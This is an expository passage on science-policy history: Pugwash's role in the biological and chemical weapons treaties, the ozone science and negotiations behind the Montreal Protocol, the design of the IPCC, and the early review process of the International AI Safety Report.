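Perry Robinson traces the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 back to Pugwash. In May 1967 Kissinger attended a Pugwash meeting on European security in Mariánské Lázně, Czechoslovakia, while the biological group was meeting in the same town. Meselson introduced him there to serious thinking about controlling biological weapons. Two years later Kissinger was President Richard Nixon's national security adviser and, in Perry Robinson's judgement, the main influence on Nixon's decision to renounce biological weapons, which opened the way to the treaty.

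The story is plausible, but it is weaker evidence of Pugwash's influence than it first seems. Kissinger and Meselson were colleagues at Harvard and could have had the same conversation there. Perry Robinson himself says that Kissinger encountered the issue on other occasions before the decision.

The other politician was Fred Mulley, the British minister responsible for the proposal to ban biological weapons separately, before chemical ones. SIPRI's contacts had encouraged British ministers to take this approach and told them about the trial inspections. Mulley told the cabinet in July 1968 that progress on chemical weapons was difficult while the United States refused to ratify the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which prohibits the use of both kinds of weapon in war. Supporters of the British plan hoped that joining a biological weapons treaty would make it harder for a state to stay outside the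 Protocol, which the United States did eventually join.

SIPRI nevertheless came to publicly oppose separate treaties for biological and chemical weapons. It argued that chemical and biological agents range continuously from those that briefly disable people to those that kill, and that a treaty covering only one end of the range would seem to excuse the use of the other. American forces were using herbicides and tear gas in Vietnam at the time. The Pugwash study group had earlier supported separation because it saw a chance of quick agreement on biological weapons alone. These people shared their values and much of their science but disagreed about policy, whereas Haas's definition of an epistemic community requires a common policy aim. Governments chose a separate treaty on biological weapons, which commits them to continue negotiating on chemical weapons.

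The Pugwash network gave governments both a reason to have a biological weapons treaty and a way to check compliance, but they adopted the treaty without the inspections. In February 1971 Pugwash held a symposium on a "Biological Agents Monitoring System" that had come out of SIPRI's work. By then the negotiating governments were already deciding against serious verification. The convention they signed has almost no machinery for checking compliance, and this gap later did it great damage.

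Pugwash then applied the method to a different treaty through a new study group on chemical weapons. The group first met in Helsinki in 1974 and held 25 meetings over 18 years with 312 people from 38 countries. It organised trial visits to industrial sites in West Germany in 1977, the United States in 1978, Sweden in 1979, Switzerland in 1982 and East Germany in 1987. Shell and Bayer were among the companies that cooperated. The visits, and even more the planning for them, taught chemical firms what a treaty would require of them and helped the experts work out how an inspector could check a plant without learning its trade secrets.

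Official negotiators later copied the approach when the Conference on Disarmament encouraged its member states to hold national trial inspections. The group also mapped who made and bought thiodiglycol around the world, since the chemical is used to make both mustard gas and ordinary products. Perry Robinson says this work influenced the treaty's lists of controlled chemicals.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 set up an international agency and provides for intrusive inspections of private industry. By the time its text was ready in 1992, national negotiators outnumbered the traditional participants at Pugwash workshops. Perry Robinson thought it too early to measure what the workshops had contributed but found it hard to imagine that they had contributed nothing. The case for Pugwash's influence is stronger here than for any of the nuclear treaties, because Pugwash did practical work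 first and officials later did the same. That order of events does not show that the treaty would have failed without Pugwash, and Perry Robinson allows that the chemical industry might have become involved anyway, though probably more slowly and with more friction.

### What crossed from the nuclear work

The format of Pugwash meetings was the easiest part to carry over from nuclear arms control. Closed workshops, personal invitations and unattributed remarks worked as well for discussing nerve gas as for missiles, and they allowed diplomats to take part who would not have joined a public campaign. By 1982, American accusations that the Soviet Union was complicit in chemical warfare in Asia had soured official relations. Pugwash (1982) recorded that most participants found the published evidence far too weak to support the charge. This may show a shared standard of proof, although the Soviet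 delegates also had reason to agree because their own government stood accused.

Few of the nuclear experts changed fields. Pugwash's organisers did much of the early work of extending its activities to biological and chemical weapons, while biologists, chemists and WHO officials supplied the knowledge. Nuclear arms control had revolved around Americans and Russians, whereas the biological study group drew heavily on Swedes, Czechoslovaks and other Europeans, and the steering committee had no Soviet scientist until 1974. The nuclear network's best asset, its direct contact with Moscow, therefore played a smaller part in the later work. Pugwash worked on both nuclear and biological weapons, but governments did not come to treat them as a single problem, and there was no substantive link between the two issues.

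The methods for verifying nuclear arms control did not carry over to biological and chemical weapons. A sealed seismic station works because a nuclear explosion shakes the ground far away and nobody sets one off routinely. A fermenter growing bacteria for a weapon produces no such signal and may look just like one that makes a vaccine. An inspector has to enter the site, read the records, talk to the staff and judge what the work is for. The biologists took their model for inspection from controls on laboratories in Western Europe, and the chemists eventually got it into a treaty.

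Judging the purpose of research is still the main difficulty in controlling biological weapons. The chemical and biological weapons group of Pugwash, which now also works on AI, met in October 2025. At the meeting, Richard Guthrie of British Pugwash listed six problems to solve in order to strengthen the ban on biological weapons. The first was how to distinguish defensive from offensive work (Pugwash, 2025).

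## Ozone scientists and the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol is a 1987 treaty under which countries have almost stopped making the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Every UN member state has joined, and the treaty's Ozone Secretariat says that 99.5% of these chemicals have been phased out so far. Peter Haas used the treaty as one of his cases. It is easier to study than Pugwash because the scientists published their predictions and measurements, so researchers can compare what the scientists knew at a given time with what governments then agreed to do.

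### How CFCs destroy ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule. Most of it is in the stratosphere, where it absorbs ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon that manufacturers once put in spray cans, refrigerators and foams. They barely react with anything, which made them safe to handle but also meant that nothing in the lower atmosphere removed them.

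In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, worked out where the gases end up. CFCs drift upwards until, at 20 to 40 kilometres, ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine atoms. Each chlorine atom then starts a cycle:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom destroys an ozone molecule in one reaction and is freed by a second to destroy another, so a small amount of chlorine can remove a great deal of ozone. Molina and Rowland estimated that CFCs would last 40 to 150 years in the atmosphere and that, at constant emissions, their concentration would eventually reach 10 to 30 times its level at the time. Because the gases rise slowly, the damage would keep growing for a while after emissions stopped. Governments that waited for proof of harm would therefore act too late to prevent much of it.

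Some of the groundwork came from a dispute over supersonic aircraft. In the early 1970s the US government paid for research into whether their exhaust would destroy ozone through a similar cycle involving nitrogen oxides. Chemists therefore already had models of the stratosphere, and Molina and Rowland could compare the two cycles directly.

By 1974, nobody had measured a global loss of ozone. (Simulations in *The emergence of human influence on the ozone layer by the 1960s*, published in 2026, indicate that losses in the upper stratosphere had exceeded natural variation by 1964.) The case for action was based on models, and their results kept changing as chemists measured reaction rates more accurately. Committees of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated the eventual loss at about 7% in 1976, 16.5% in 1979, 5 to 9% in 1982 and 2 to 4% in 1984, so by the mid-1980s the problem looked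 smaller than it had for years.

In May 1985, Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported a loss of ozone over Antarctica that no model had predicted. By 1984, the spring ozone layer over Halley Bay, where they took their measurements, was only about two-thirds as thick as in earlier decades, according to UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*. In *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* (1985), they noted that models for 30° north implied only small changes for at least another decade, and that people often took these results as estimates for the whole globe.

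The three authors suspected chlorine, but the known reactions were too slow to destroy so much ozone in a few weeks. Bowman (1986) found signs in satellite data that changes in air circulation had contributed to the decline, and a third theory was that nitrogen oxides produced by solar activity were responsible. In *On the depletion of Antarctic ozone* (1986), Solomon, Garcia and colleagues proposed the explanation that held up: reactions on the surfaces of polar stratospheric clouds convert chlorine from inactive compounds into forms that attack ozone when the sun returns in spring. Molina and Rowland had considered only reactions between gases, and had pointed out that almost nothing was known about reactions on particles.

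### From Vienna to London

Governments had begun negotiating before anyone knew about the ozone hole. In March 1985, 20 states and the European Community signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on research and monitoring but did not limit any chemical. During the negotiations, each side had proposed roughly what it had already done at home. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted a worldwide ban on CFCs in spray cans, while the Community preferred a cap on production capacity, which would have left its factories room to grow.

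In late 1986 the United States proposed freezing CFC use and then cutting it in steps by up to 95%, with regular reviews of the science. Early the next year the European Community offered a freeze and a 20% cut. The protocol that 24 states and the Community signed in Montreal on 16 September 1987 fell between the two. It froze consumption of five CFCs at 1986 levels from mid-1989, then required a 20% cut from mid-1993 and a 50% cut from mid-1998. Developing countries that used few CFCs had ten more years to comply. The protocol defined consumption as production plus imports, minus exports and amounts destroyed, so a country could not meet its target by closing factories and buying abroad.

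The strongest evidence about the hole came just afterwards. In August and September 1987 NASA flew research aircraft into it from southern Chile and found that ozone fell sharply where chlorine monoxide, the ClO in the cycle above, was abundant. On 15 March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, more than 100 scientists led by Robert Watson of NASA, reported that ozone over the northern mid-latitudes had fallen by 1.7 to 3% between 1969 and 1986. The panel also concluded that some satellite readings had greatly exaggerated the loss because part of the instrument had degraded. Someone applying Haas's definition would look for this kind of correction, since the larger figure would have suited people who wanted a ban.

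DuPont, the largest CFC producer, changed its position within days. On 4 March its chairman had told three US senators that the evidence did not call for drastic cuts. On 24 March the company announced that it would phase out production. In September Lee Thomas, head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), called for a total ban, and in March 1989 the European Community agreed to end its own use by the end of the century. Governments meeting in London in June 1990 agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000. They also created a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs, which helped bring China and India into the treaty.

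### Haas's network

In *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), Peter Haas argues that an epistemic community of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials gathered the evidence, took it to governments and manufacturers, and helped them write their policies. Their methods ranged from persuading individuals to capturing the channels through which governments made decisions. Above all, they influenced the United States and DuPont, and this changed the situation other governments and firms faced. Haas claims that the experts affected the timing and strictness of the controls, not that they caused the treaty.

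A chart based on his work, *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, names these people among its members:

| Member | Post | Part in the story |
|---|---|---|
| Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina | University of California, Irvine | Worked out how CFCs destroy ozone |
| Ralph Cicerone and Richard Stolarski | University of Michigan; NASA | Described the chlorine cycle independently in 1974 |
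| Paul Crutzen | Max Planck Institute for Chemistry | Showed that nitrogen oxides destroy ozone |
| Michael McElroy and Steven Wofsy | Harvard University | Modelled the chemistry; McElroy testified to Congress |
| Joseph Farman | British Antarctic Survey | Led the team that reported the ozone hole |
| Robert Watson | NASA | Organised the main scientific assessments |
| Richard Benedick | US State Department | Led the American negotiators |
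| John Negroponte | US State Department | Headed Benedick's bureau and defended its position in Washington |

Mostafa Tolba, executive director of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), which hosted the talks, pressed governments to agree. In April 1987 UNEP brought modellers together to test the same control strategies in their different models. Their results agreed closely enough for Tolba to tell delegates later that month that scientific disagreement was no longer a reason to delay.

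The network mattered most in Washington. In spring 1987 several officials in the Reagan administration, including the interior secretary Donald Hodel, tried to weaken the American position. Newspapers reported that Hodel had suggested people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses. The State Department and the EPA resisted, and in June President Reagan sided with them. American economic interests alone do not easily explain this episode, because the administration was divided and the side working with the scientists won.

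Britain is a harder case for Haas. British scientists had discovered the ozone hole, yet in 1987 their government was among the most reluctant in Europe. Farman held no post that let him shape its position. British policy shifted in 1988, after an official review group of scientists had begun to publish reports on ozone. Margaret Thatcher's government hosted an international conference on ozone in March 1989. This sequence fits Haas's emphasis on access to decision-makers. But the Trends Panel and DuPont had also changed the debate by then, so the British case does not show how much the review group contributed.

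The membership list is also a problem. Benedick and Negroponte were diplomats whose job was to make policy. If an official who favours strict controls counts as a member, the claim that the community influenced the government is partly true by definition. The scientists on the list meet Haas's criteria much better. They shared a causal theory and standards of evidence, and by 1987 most wanted deep cuts. They could also sound like campaigners. One who worked with a non-governmental organisation told Haas that opponents were "Martians … with a different standard of values".

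Much of the evidence comes from people who took part. Haas conducted more than 35 interviews between 1988 and 1990, when the treaty was already a success, and Benedick wrote one of the standard histories. *Introduction to the special issue on ozone layer protection and climate change* (Canan, Andersen and colleagues, 2015) presents further accounts by the scientists, diplomats, regulators and activists involved. As with Pugwash, participants may overstate their own role.

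### Trade threats and substitutes

One rival explanation is American power. In early 1987 senators introduced two bills that would have cut CFCs at home and restricted imports from countries without similar controls. At a hearing that May, Senator John Chafee asked Benedick whether the bills had helped in the negotiations, and Benedick said they had. The protocol also restricts trade in CFCs with countries outside it, so a country that stayed out risked losing its suppliers and customers.

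Trade pressure helps to explain why reluctant governments joined, including many that had no ozone scientists of their own, but not why the United States wanted deep cuts in the first place. Haas's account explains the American position, and it fits quite well with the trade explanation because he argues that the experts worked largely through American power. Luck also played a smaller part. A committee of past, present and future chairs of the European Community's environment ministers drafted the Community's position, and the chair rotated every six months. Britain's turn on the committee ended in mid-1987, which according to Haas left the committee free to support stricter controls, although Britain could still block them in the full council.

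Another rival explanation emphasizes the manufacturers' interests and influence. CFCs were an old product with thin profits, and a firm that was ahead in developing substitutes could gain if governments banned CFCs. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, argues that companies had a central role because the problem lent itself to a technological solution and they controlled the technology. He disputes the usual account, in which states set rules and firms adapt. The companies could influence how quickly governments thought a ban was possible.

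Commercial interest does not easily explain the timing of DuPont's decision to phase out CFCs. The company had cut back its research on substitutes in the early 1980s, when regulation seemed unlikely. By 1986 it accepted international limits on CFCs, but in early March 1988 it was still resisting drastic cuts. Three weeks later it announced a phase-out. Its commercial position can hardly have changed much in that time, but the Trends Panel's report had appeared. Competition for new markets probably made the decision easier, and it is a better explanation than the science for why other producers soon followed.

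The later case of methyl bromide gives Falkner stronger support. Farmers use this gas to kill pests in soil, but it also destroys ozone. Governments agreed to end most of its use in developed countries by 2005, but kept granting exemptions for more than a decade, many to American growers who said they had no workable alternative. The treaty and its scientific advisers were the same as for CFCs. The two cases differed mainly in the substitutes available and in how strongly users resisted.

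### The hole that negotiators set aside

The political scientist Karen Litfin challenged Haas more directly in *Ozone Discourses* (1994). She argued that scientific knowledge does not by itself determine policy. Intermediaries, such as analysts at the EPA, select and frame it for officials, and the framing affects which policies seem reasonable. For example, calculations of future skin cancers depended heavily on the assumed growth rate of CFC emissions, and atmospheric chemists could not say which rate was right. According to Haas, scenarios in which emissions grew by 2.5% a year gave health effects 90% greater than scenarios with growth of 1.2%.

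Litfin's best evidence is the treatment of the ozone hole. In 1987 scientists still disagreed about its cause, and the models could not reproduce it, so negotiators deliberately left it out of their calculations. They based the protocol on models of gradual, global loss. The 50% cut was a compromise between what the Americans and the Europeans wanted and did not follow from those models. In Litfin's view, the hole still affected the talks by making people take the worst forecasts seriously and strengthening the argument for precaution.

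Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had explained the ozone hole, contrary to the popular story in which scientists discovered the hole, explained it and persuaded governments to act. Litfin's argument can explain why governments agreed to deep cuts when many models predicted fairly small ozone losses, which is difficult to explain if policy follows from scientific consensus. Her argument is hard to test, however, because nobody can rerun the negotiations without the hole. It also works less well for the period after September 1987, when the measurements became much clearer and governments tightened the controls in response.

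Haas's argument requires only a narrower scientific consensus than the one described in popular accounts. By 1987 most atmospheric scientists agreed that chlorine from CFCs would destroy ozone, but they disagreed about ozone loss over Antarctica and about how large the global loss would be. Their agreement was enough to justify controls but not to determine how strict those controls should be, which was decided politically.

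### Why the controls tightened so quickly

Edward Parson, who studies environmental policy, shifted attention to the years after Montreal. In *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), he argued that expert assessments succeed or fail largely because of how people organise them. In the 1970s several countries had produced separate reports, and each side in the debate could quote the one it preferred. Watson's 1985 international assessment, sponsored by NASA, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), UNEP and other bodies, made this much harder.

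Parson gave even more weight to the technology panel that governments set up under the protocol. It brought in engineers from the industries that used CFCs, such as electronics firms that cleaned circuit boards with them. These engineers knew which uses of CFCs were essential and which were merely convenient. Many also wanted solutions for their own companies, so the panel's meetings helped them find substitutes as well as report on them. In its first review, in 1989, the panel concluded that governments could cut the five CFCs by at least 95% by 2000, although many firms had called far smaller cuts unrealistic a year earlier.

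The London phase-out followed in 1990. Parson can explain why governments went from a 50% cut to a full ban in less than three years, and why they later brought the date forward to 1996 for developed countries. Atmospheric science had shown that deeper cuts were desirable, but only people with practical knowledge of the industry could show that they were affordable. His explanation does not cover the Montreal Protocol itself, because the panels did not exist when governments signed it. The scientists, American pressure and fear of the ozone hole are still the main explanations for that agreement.

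### How the panels work

The protocol requires governments to reassess its controls at least every four years in the light of current scientific, environmental, technical and economic information, and to convene expert panels beforehand. Advice is therefore a legal part of the treaty and does not depend on whether ministers feel like asking for it. Three panels now do the work:

- The Scientific Assessment Panel reports on the atmosphere.
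- The Environmental Effects Assessment Panel covers the consequences of ozone loss and ultraviolet light for people, crops and ecosystems.
- The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel examines substitutes, their cost and requests for exemptions. It has committees for particular uses, such as foams and methyl bromide.

Having separate panels for the atmosphere and for technology keeps arguments about cost out of the assessment of the atmosphere. It also lets an engineer from a refrigeration company advise on refrigerants without having a say in the estimates of ozone loss. The technology panel's members serve as individuals, disclose their interests and try to reach consensus. These measures do not remove the conflict of interest, but the panel would know much less without industry's experts.

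The 2026 scientific assessment illustrates the routine. Its co-chairs come from Britain, Rwanda and two American agencies, and hundreds of experts write or review it, according to *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) from NOAA, the US agency for oceans and the atmosphere. Under NOAA's timetable, second drafts were due in January and outside reviewers would read them from late April. The assessment could cite only papers that journals had accepted by 1 June, so its authors could not rely on unpublished claims. In July experts met in Geneva to go through the executive summary. Scientists control its wording, and governments do not negotiate it line by line. After his ozone work, Watson helped to take international assessment into climate science, where governments insisted on a larger role.

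Between the major reports, governments can put specific questions to the panels. In one recent decision, they asked about HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, because the amount in the atmosphere implied larger emissions than countries had reported. The scientific and technology panels each replied from their own area of expertise. In November 2026 governments requested further analysis but, according to the Ozone Secretariat, failed to agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations.

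Two other features make the advice more effective. Governments can speed up the phase-out of a chemical already on the treaty's list through an "adjustment", which binds all members without a new round of ratification, though adding a new chemical requires a formal amendment. Poorer countries also receive money to help them follow the advice, with US$695 million agreed for 2027 to 2029.

Another field could copy the fixed review cycle, the separate panels, the right to ask questions and the adjustment rule, but the measurements would be harder to copy. CFCs mix through the atmosphere, so scientists can check national reports without entering a factory. Biological weapons and AI systems leave no comparable trace in the air. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned CFC had risen, and a year later they traced much of the increase to eastern China, after which emissions fell.

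### When the ozone layer will recover

According to WMO, the 2022 assessment projected that, if current policies continue, ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. Ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have already fallen by about a third from their peak around 2000, relative to levels before the hole appeared (WMO, *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*).

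Weather changes the size of the ozone hole so much that a single year is little evidence of whether the ozone layer is recovering. The 2025 hole was among the five weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026), while NOAA (2026) ranked the 2026 hole as the seventh-largest in 48 years. NOAA attributed its size to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of winds that traps cold air over Antarctica. The 2026 hole would have been even larger if chlorine levels had been as high as they were in 2000.

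A gap in the treaty may delay the ozone layer's recovery. Governments exempted ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw materials for other products (feedstocks), because they expected only about 0.5% to leak and production to decline. But use rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). In *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer*, Reimann and colleagues (2026) estimated typical leakage at 3.6% and calculated that it could delay recovery in the mid-latitudes by 7 years, with a range of 6 to 11.

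The University of Bristol's *Industrial chemicals delay recovery of the ozone layer* translates this into a new date of about 2073. That date is not comparable with WMO's 2040 for most of the world, because it starts from a 2066 estimate for when chlorine and bromine in the mid-latitude stratosphere return to their 1980 level, and ozone itself can recover earlier. The University of Maryland's *High Emissions from Feedstocks and Aged Equipment are Delaying Ozone Recovery* explains that the chlorine and bromine estimate was 2049 in the 2006 assessment and had already been pushed later, partly because old equipment leaked more than expected and partly because scientists revised how long the gases last. Susan Solomon, who helped to explain the hole in 1986 and worked on the new study, calls the feedstock chemicals "a bug in the system" in MIT's *Regulatory loophole could delay ozone recovery*.

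## The IPCC and the scientific panels on AI compared with it

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reviews research on climate change for the world's governments. WMO and UNEP founded it in 1988, a year after the Montreal Protocol, and some of the people who shaped it had worked on ozone. Governments play a much larger part in its reports than in the ozone assessments. Two newer bodies review research on artificial intelligence. People often call the one at the United Nations an "IPCC for AI", although its designers left out most of the IPCC's structure and procedures.

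### From ozone to climate

In 1985 UNEP, WMO and the International Council of Scientific Unions (ICSU) brought climate scientists to a workshop in Villach, Austria. The scientists attended as individuals. They agreed that in the first half of the 21st century the world would warm more than it ever had in human history, and they urged researchers and policymakers to start working together to examine possible responses. Six years earlier, the First World Climate Conference had not called for policy action.

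*Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process* (Agrawala 1997) traces the IPCC's origins largely to an initiative by Mostafa Tolba, UNEP's executive director, and the American reaction to it. Tolba had just steered governments to the Vienna Convention on ozone and wanted to repeat that success. He consulted WMO and ICSU about a climate convention and wrote to US secretary of state George Shultz, urging the United States to act. Agrawala had worked for the IPCC in 1994 and 1995, and he relied partly on the recollections of people who helped design it.

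The three organisations first set up an Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases in July 1986. Each chose two of the group's six members. All were distinguished scientists, but the group had no budget and no duty to report to any government. Bert Bolin, a Swedish meteorologist in the group, recalled that it had "no money and no muscle". Another member, Gordon Goodman, eventually found a private grant for two workshops in Villach and Bellagio in late 1987.

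Many participants in these workshops wanted vigorous action despite the uncertainty and proposed limiting warming to 0.1°C per decade. Agrawala objects that the science could not support one threshold for the whole world, and that deciding how much warming is tolerable is a value judgement. In June 1988 a conference in Toronto called on governments to cut carbon dioxide emissions 20% by 2005. The advisory group declined and last met in 1990.

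The scientists at these meetings came fairly close to Haas's definition of an epistemic community. They shared a causal account of warming and broadly trusted the same evidence, and by 1987 many of them also shared a policy aim. But they lacked access to the officials who would have to act. Governments designed the IPCC partly to avoid another body like the advisory group, although the International Science Council, ICSU's successor, presents the group as a forerunner of the IPCC.

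### Why governments wanted their own panel

Tolba's letter to Shultz divided the American government. The Department of Energy argued that the Villach report could not justify a convention because government officials had not prepared it. Agrawala suspects another motive, since the department was running its own climate assessment and competing with Villach for the same scientists. The White House considered the evidence inconclusive and feared the cost of acting on it. The Environmental Protection Agency and the State Department liked the idea of a convention but wanted governments to take part in an assessment first.

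The agencies compromised by proposing an "intergovernmental mechanism" to assess the science. This satisfied the Department of Energy's demand for official experts and gave the White House time. It also made an eventual convention more likely, because other governments would take part. WMO's Executive Council adopted the proposal in June 1987, a few months before the Bellagio workshop and a year before the Toronto conference. Those meetings therefore could not have prompted governments to create the IPCC, although some participants later credited them with doing so.

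Tolba brought ambition and experience from the ozone negotiations to climate, but his record there also made American officials wary of him. He had alienated some of Washington's Latin American allies during those negotiations, and the officials did not want him to have as much control over climate policy. According to Agrawala, both WMO and the United States reportedly tried to stop him from "capturing" climate as he had captured ozone. The American proposal therefore made WMO and UNEP joint sponsors.

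Agrawala thinks one could make a convincing case that climate science in 1985 was at least as strong as ozone science was when governments signed the Vienna Convention. If so, the quality of the evidence cannot explain why governments agreed to a convention on ozone that year but not on climate. Agrawala points instead to the cost of acting. Governments could phase out CFCs without rebuilding their economies, whereas a serious response to climate change meant restructuring the energy supply. An influential group of governments had also wanted an ozone treaty before the talks began, and no such group existed for climate.

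Other governments had their own reasons for taking part. Pearce and Mahony (2023) report that several developing countries were uneasy about the new panel's position between science and policy, because Western scientists dominated the field and might dictate its terms. Bolin, who became the first chair, told a colleague that many countries did not trust assessments their own people had taken no part in. The IPCC planned a small core membership for each working group but soon abandoned the plan. Fourteen countries outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, sent delegations to the first plenary in 1988, and 98 sent delegations to the 1995 plenary.

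Like Tolba, N. Sundararaman linked the new panel to earlier work on the atmosphere. An American official seconded to WMO, he had begun his career on the Climatic Impact Assessment Program, the American study of supersonic aircraft in the early 1970s, which covered science, impacts and possible responses together. Sundararaman believed the panel should do the same, reportedly pressed the idea on his former colleagues in Washington, and helped to draft WMO's 1987 resolution. At the first plenary, Tolba proposed three working groups, on science, impacts and responses, and most delegations agreed.

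Sundararaman is a better-documented example than most of a person bringing a practice from one project to another, because Agrawala can identify both projects and the practice, which was a way of organising an assessment. Neither Sundararaman nor Tolba brought over the ozone negotiators' willingness to act.

### How the IPCC writes its reports

The IPCC assesses published research rather than doing its own, and governments are involved both before and after its authors write. According to the InterAcademy Partnership's *Climate Change Assessments*, representatives of 194 governments agree on the scope of each assessment and elect its scientific leaders. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and the leaders choose among the nominees, seeking a balance of regions and expertise.

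Each draft then goes through two rounds of review. Outside experts comment first, and governments and experts comment on the revised version. For the 1995 report on impacts, about 700 experts from 58 countries took part in the first round, and 20 to 60 of them read each chapter. The IPCC had no formal review rules for its first assessment and relied on scientific custom. It adopted a common procedure in 1993, after governments began negotiating a treaty and industry lobbies began scrutinizing its work.

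The IPCC differs most from the ozone panels in the last stage, when government delegates go through each report's short summary for policymakers line by line until nobody objects. The long chapters do not need this approval, but the summary has to be consistent with them. Delegates mostly argue about emphasis. Industrialised countries prefer to stress that most future emissions will come from developing countries, while developing countries prefer to stress who produced most of the past emissions. Both statements can be true, so the evidence cannot settle which should come first.

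A British diplomat who attended the 1990 plenary in Sundsvall, Sweden, said it ended at four in the morning, a day late, with delegates on the podium shouting at each other. Agrawala notes that the text such sessions produce is often vague and full of caveats, but he finds it easier to defend scientifically than the Bellagio workshop's limit on warming. He suggested letting a large majority approve summaries so that one or two governments could not hold up the rest, but the IPCC has kept consensus.

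Governments can also catch problems that authors miss. In 1995 the working group on economics valued a life at $1.5 million in rich countries and $150,000 in developing ones when it estimated the damage from climate change. Reviewers had objected, but the writing team had wide discretion over which comments to accept. The report failed to win approval in plenary that July, the first time this had happened. The dispute was over a moral choice within an economic model, and delegates from developing countries had good reason to raise it.

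### Haas's doubts and the panel's defenders

Peter Haas did not count climate as a success for his theory. In *When does power listen to truth?* (2004), he argued that science influences policy most when experts reach agreement away from politics before taking it to officials. The IPCC does not meet this condition well. Governments created it to keep some control over the science. They have a say in who writes its reports, and they negotiate the wording of its summaries, so an official who dislikes a conclusion can try to soften it before it becomes the consensus.

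Agrawala's account of peer review gives another reason to doubt that the IPCC's authors form one epistemic community. The natural scientists in the first working group had recognised experts and common standards, so they could run a review much like a journal's. Researchers in the second group, on impacts, were less organised. Lawyers and negotiators dominated the third group, on responses, and in the first assessment the IPCC's leaders did not try to apply scientific peer review to its work. In effect, the first group was the network that shared causal beliefs and tests of validity, but the third group handled the policy questions.

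The panel's defenders can reply that it did something an independent network could not. Jean Ripert, the French diplomat who chaired the negotiations for the 1992 climate convention, told Agrawala that the IPCC's intergovernmental form had educated many officials about the problem and made them willing to negotiate. Ripert had also chaired an IPCC committee, so he was not a neutral witness, but his explanation is plausible. Officials who have spent a week arguing over a sentence about sea level know the evidence for it, and a government that has approved that sentence will find it awkward to dispute in the next talks.

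The IPCC also established common facts in a more practical way. With the OECD, it produced methods for estimating a country's greenhouse gas emissions, which governments worldwide use to draw up their national inventories. Negotiators can then argue about who should cut emissions without first arguing about how to count them. Governments have accepted much of the IPCC's science, but emissions have continued to rise, so the result falls well short of what happened with CFCs. In Haas's terms, the panel created consensual knowledge about the climate but did not give governments a shared idea of their interests.

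Governments gained that knowledge, but the IPCC lost some scientific independence. The chapter *Origin and Design* points out that making the IPCC intergovernmental gave policymakers a direct way to influence its work. The IPCC is therefore easiest to defend on broad findings that most governments can accept, and hardest to defend where a few governments have a great deal to lose.

### Robert Watson's career

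Robert Watson, who had organised the main ozone reports of the 1980s, carried more from ozone assessment into other fields than anyone else. He co-chaired the IPCC's working group on impacts for the 1995 assessment and became chair of the whole panel in 1997. Agrawala cites him that year on two reforms under discussion. One would give assessments a stronger regional focus. The other would set up editorial boards to check that authors dealt properly with reviewers' comments, because the dispute over the value of a life had exposed a weakness in how they did so. The IPCC later appointed review editors, a version of the second reform.

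Governments voted Watson out as chair despite his reputation. In February 2001 a lobbyist for the oil company ExxonMobil asked the White House in a memo whether the United States could have him replaced. In April 2002 the Bush administration backed another candidate, the Indian engineer and economist Rajendra Pachauri, who won the vote among governments by 76 to 49. The memo does not show that ExxonMobil decided the result, since many developing countries had their own reasons to prefer a chair from the developing world.

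Watson went on to co-chair a large international assessment of ecosystems. From 2016 to 2019 he chaired the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), which governments had founded in 2012. IPBES closely resembles the IPCC and also has a plenary of governments that approves its summaries. Watson worked on assessments of three global problems in turn. His career is strong evidence that skill in running assessments can transfer between fields, but much weaker evidence that cooperation transfers too, because each new panel had to win over governments again.

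A panel can lose an important member even when it gives governments this much control. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international bodies and agreements, including the IPCC, IPBES and the climate convention. American scientists can still contribute to the IPCC, because observer organisations may nominate authors. But the US government, whose divided agencies had proposed an intergovernmental panel, would no longer take part in approving the IPCC's findings.

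### The International AI Safety Report

The first body to do similar work on AI began at a summit of governments at Bletchley Park, Britain, in November 2023. The governments asked for a shared review of the evidence on advanced AI, and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio agreed to chair it. According to the UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, the first full edition followed an interim version and appeared in January 2025, ahead of a summit in France. The second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), appeared in February 2026, shortly before a summit in India.

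More than 30 people write the *International AI Safety Report*, and over 100 experts contribute. Outside specialists comment on early drafts. A fuller draft then goes to senior researchers, companies, civil society groups and an advisory panel of experts nominated by governments and international organisations. This looks much like the IPCC's review, except that governments nominate reviewers rather than authors, and the advisory panel gives only technical feedback. The writers decide which comments to accept, and Bengio has final responsibility. Governments do not approve a summary. Britain's AI Security Institute runs the secretariat jointly with Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec.

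The 2026 edition lists 32 governments and organisations among those that nominated advisers, including China but not the United States. Several of the writers still came from American universities, and two scientists at Tsinghua University in Beijing, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, were among the senior advisers. The 18 companies that reviewed the text included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but no leading Chinese developer.

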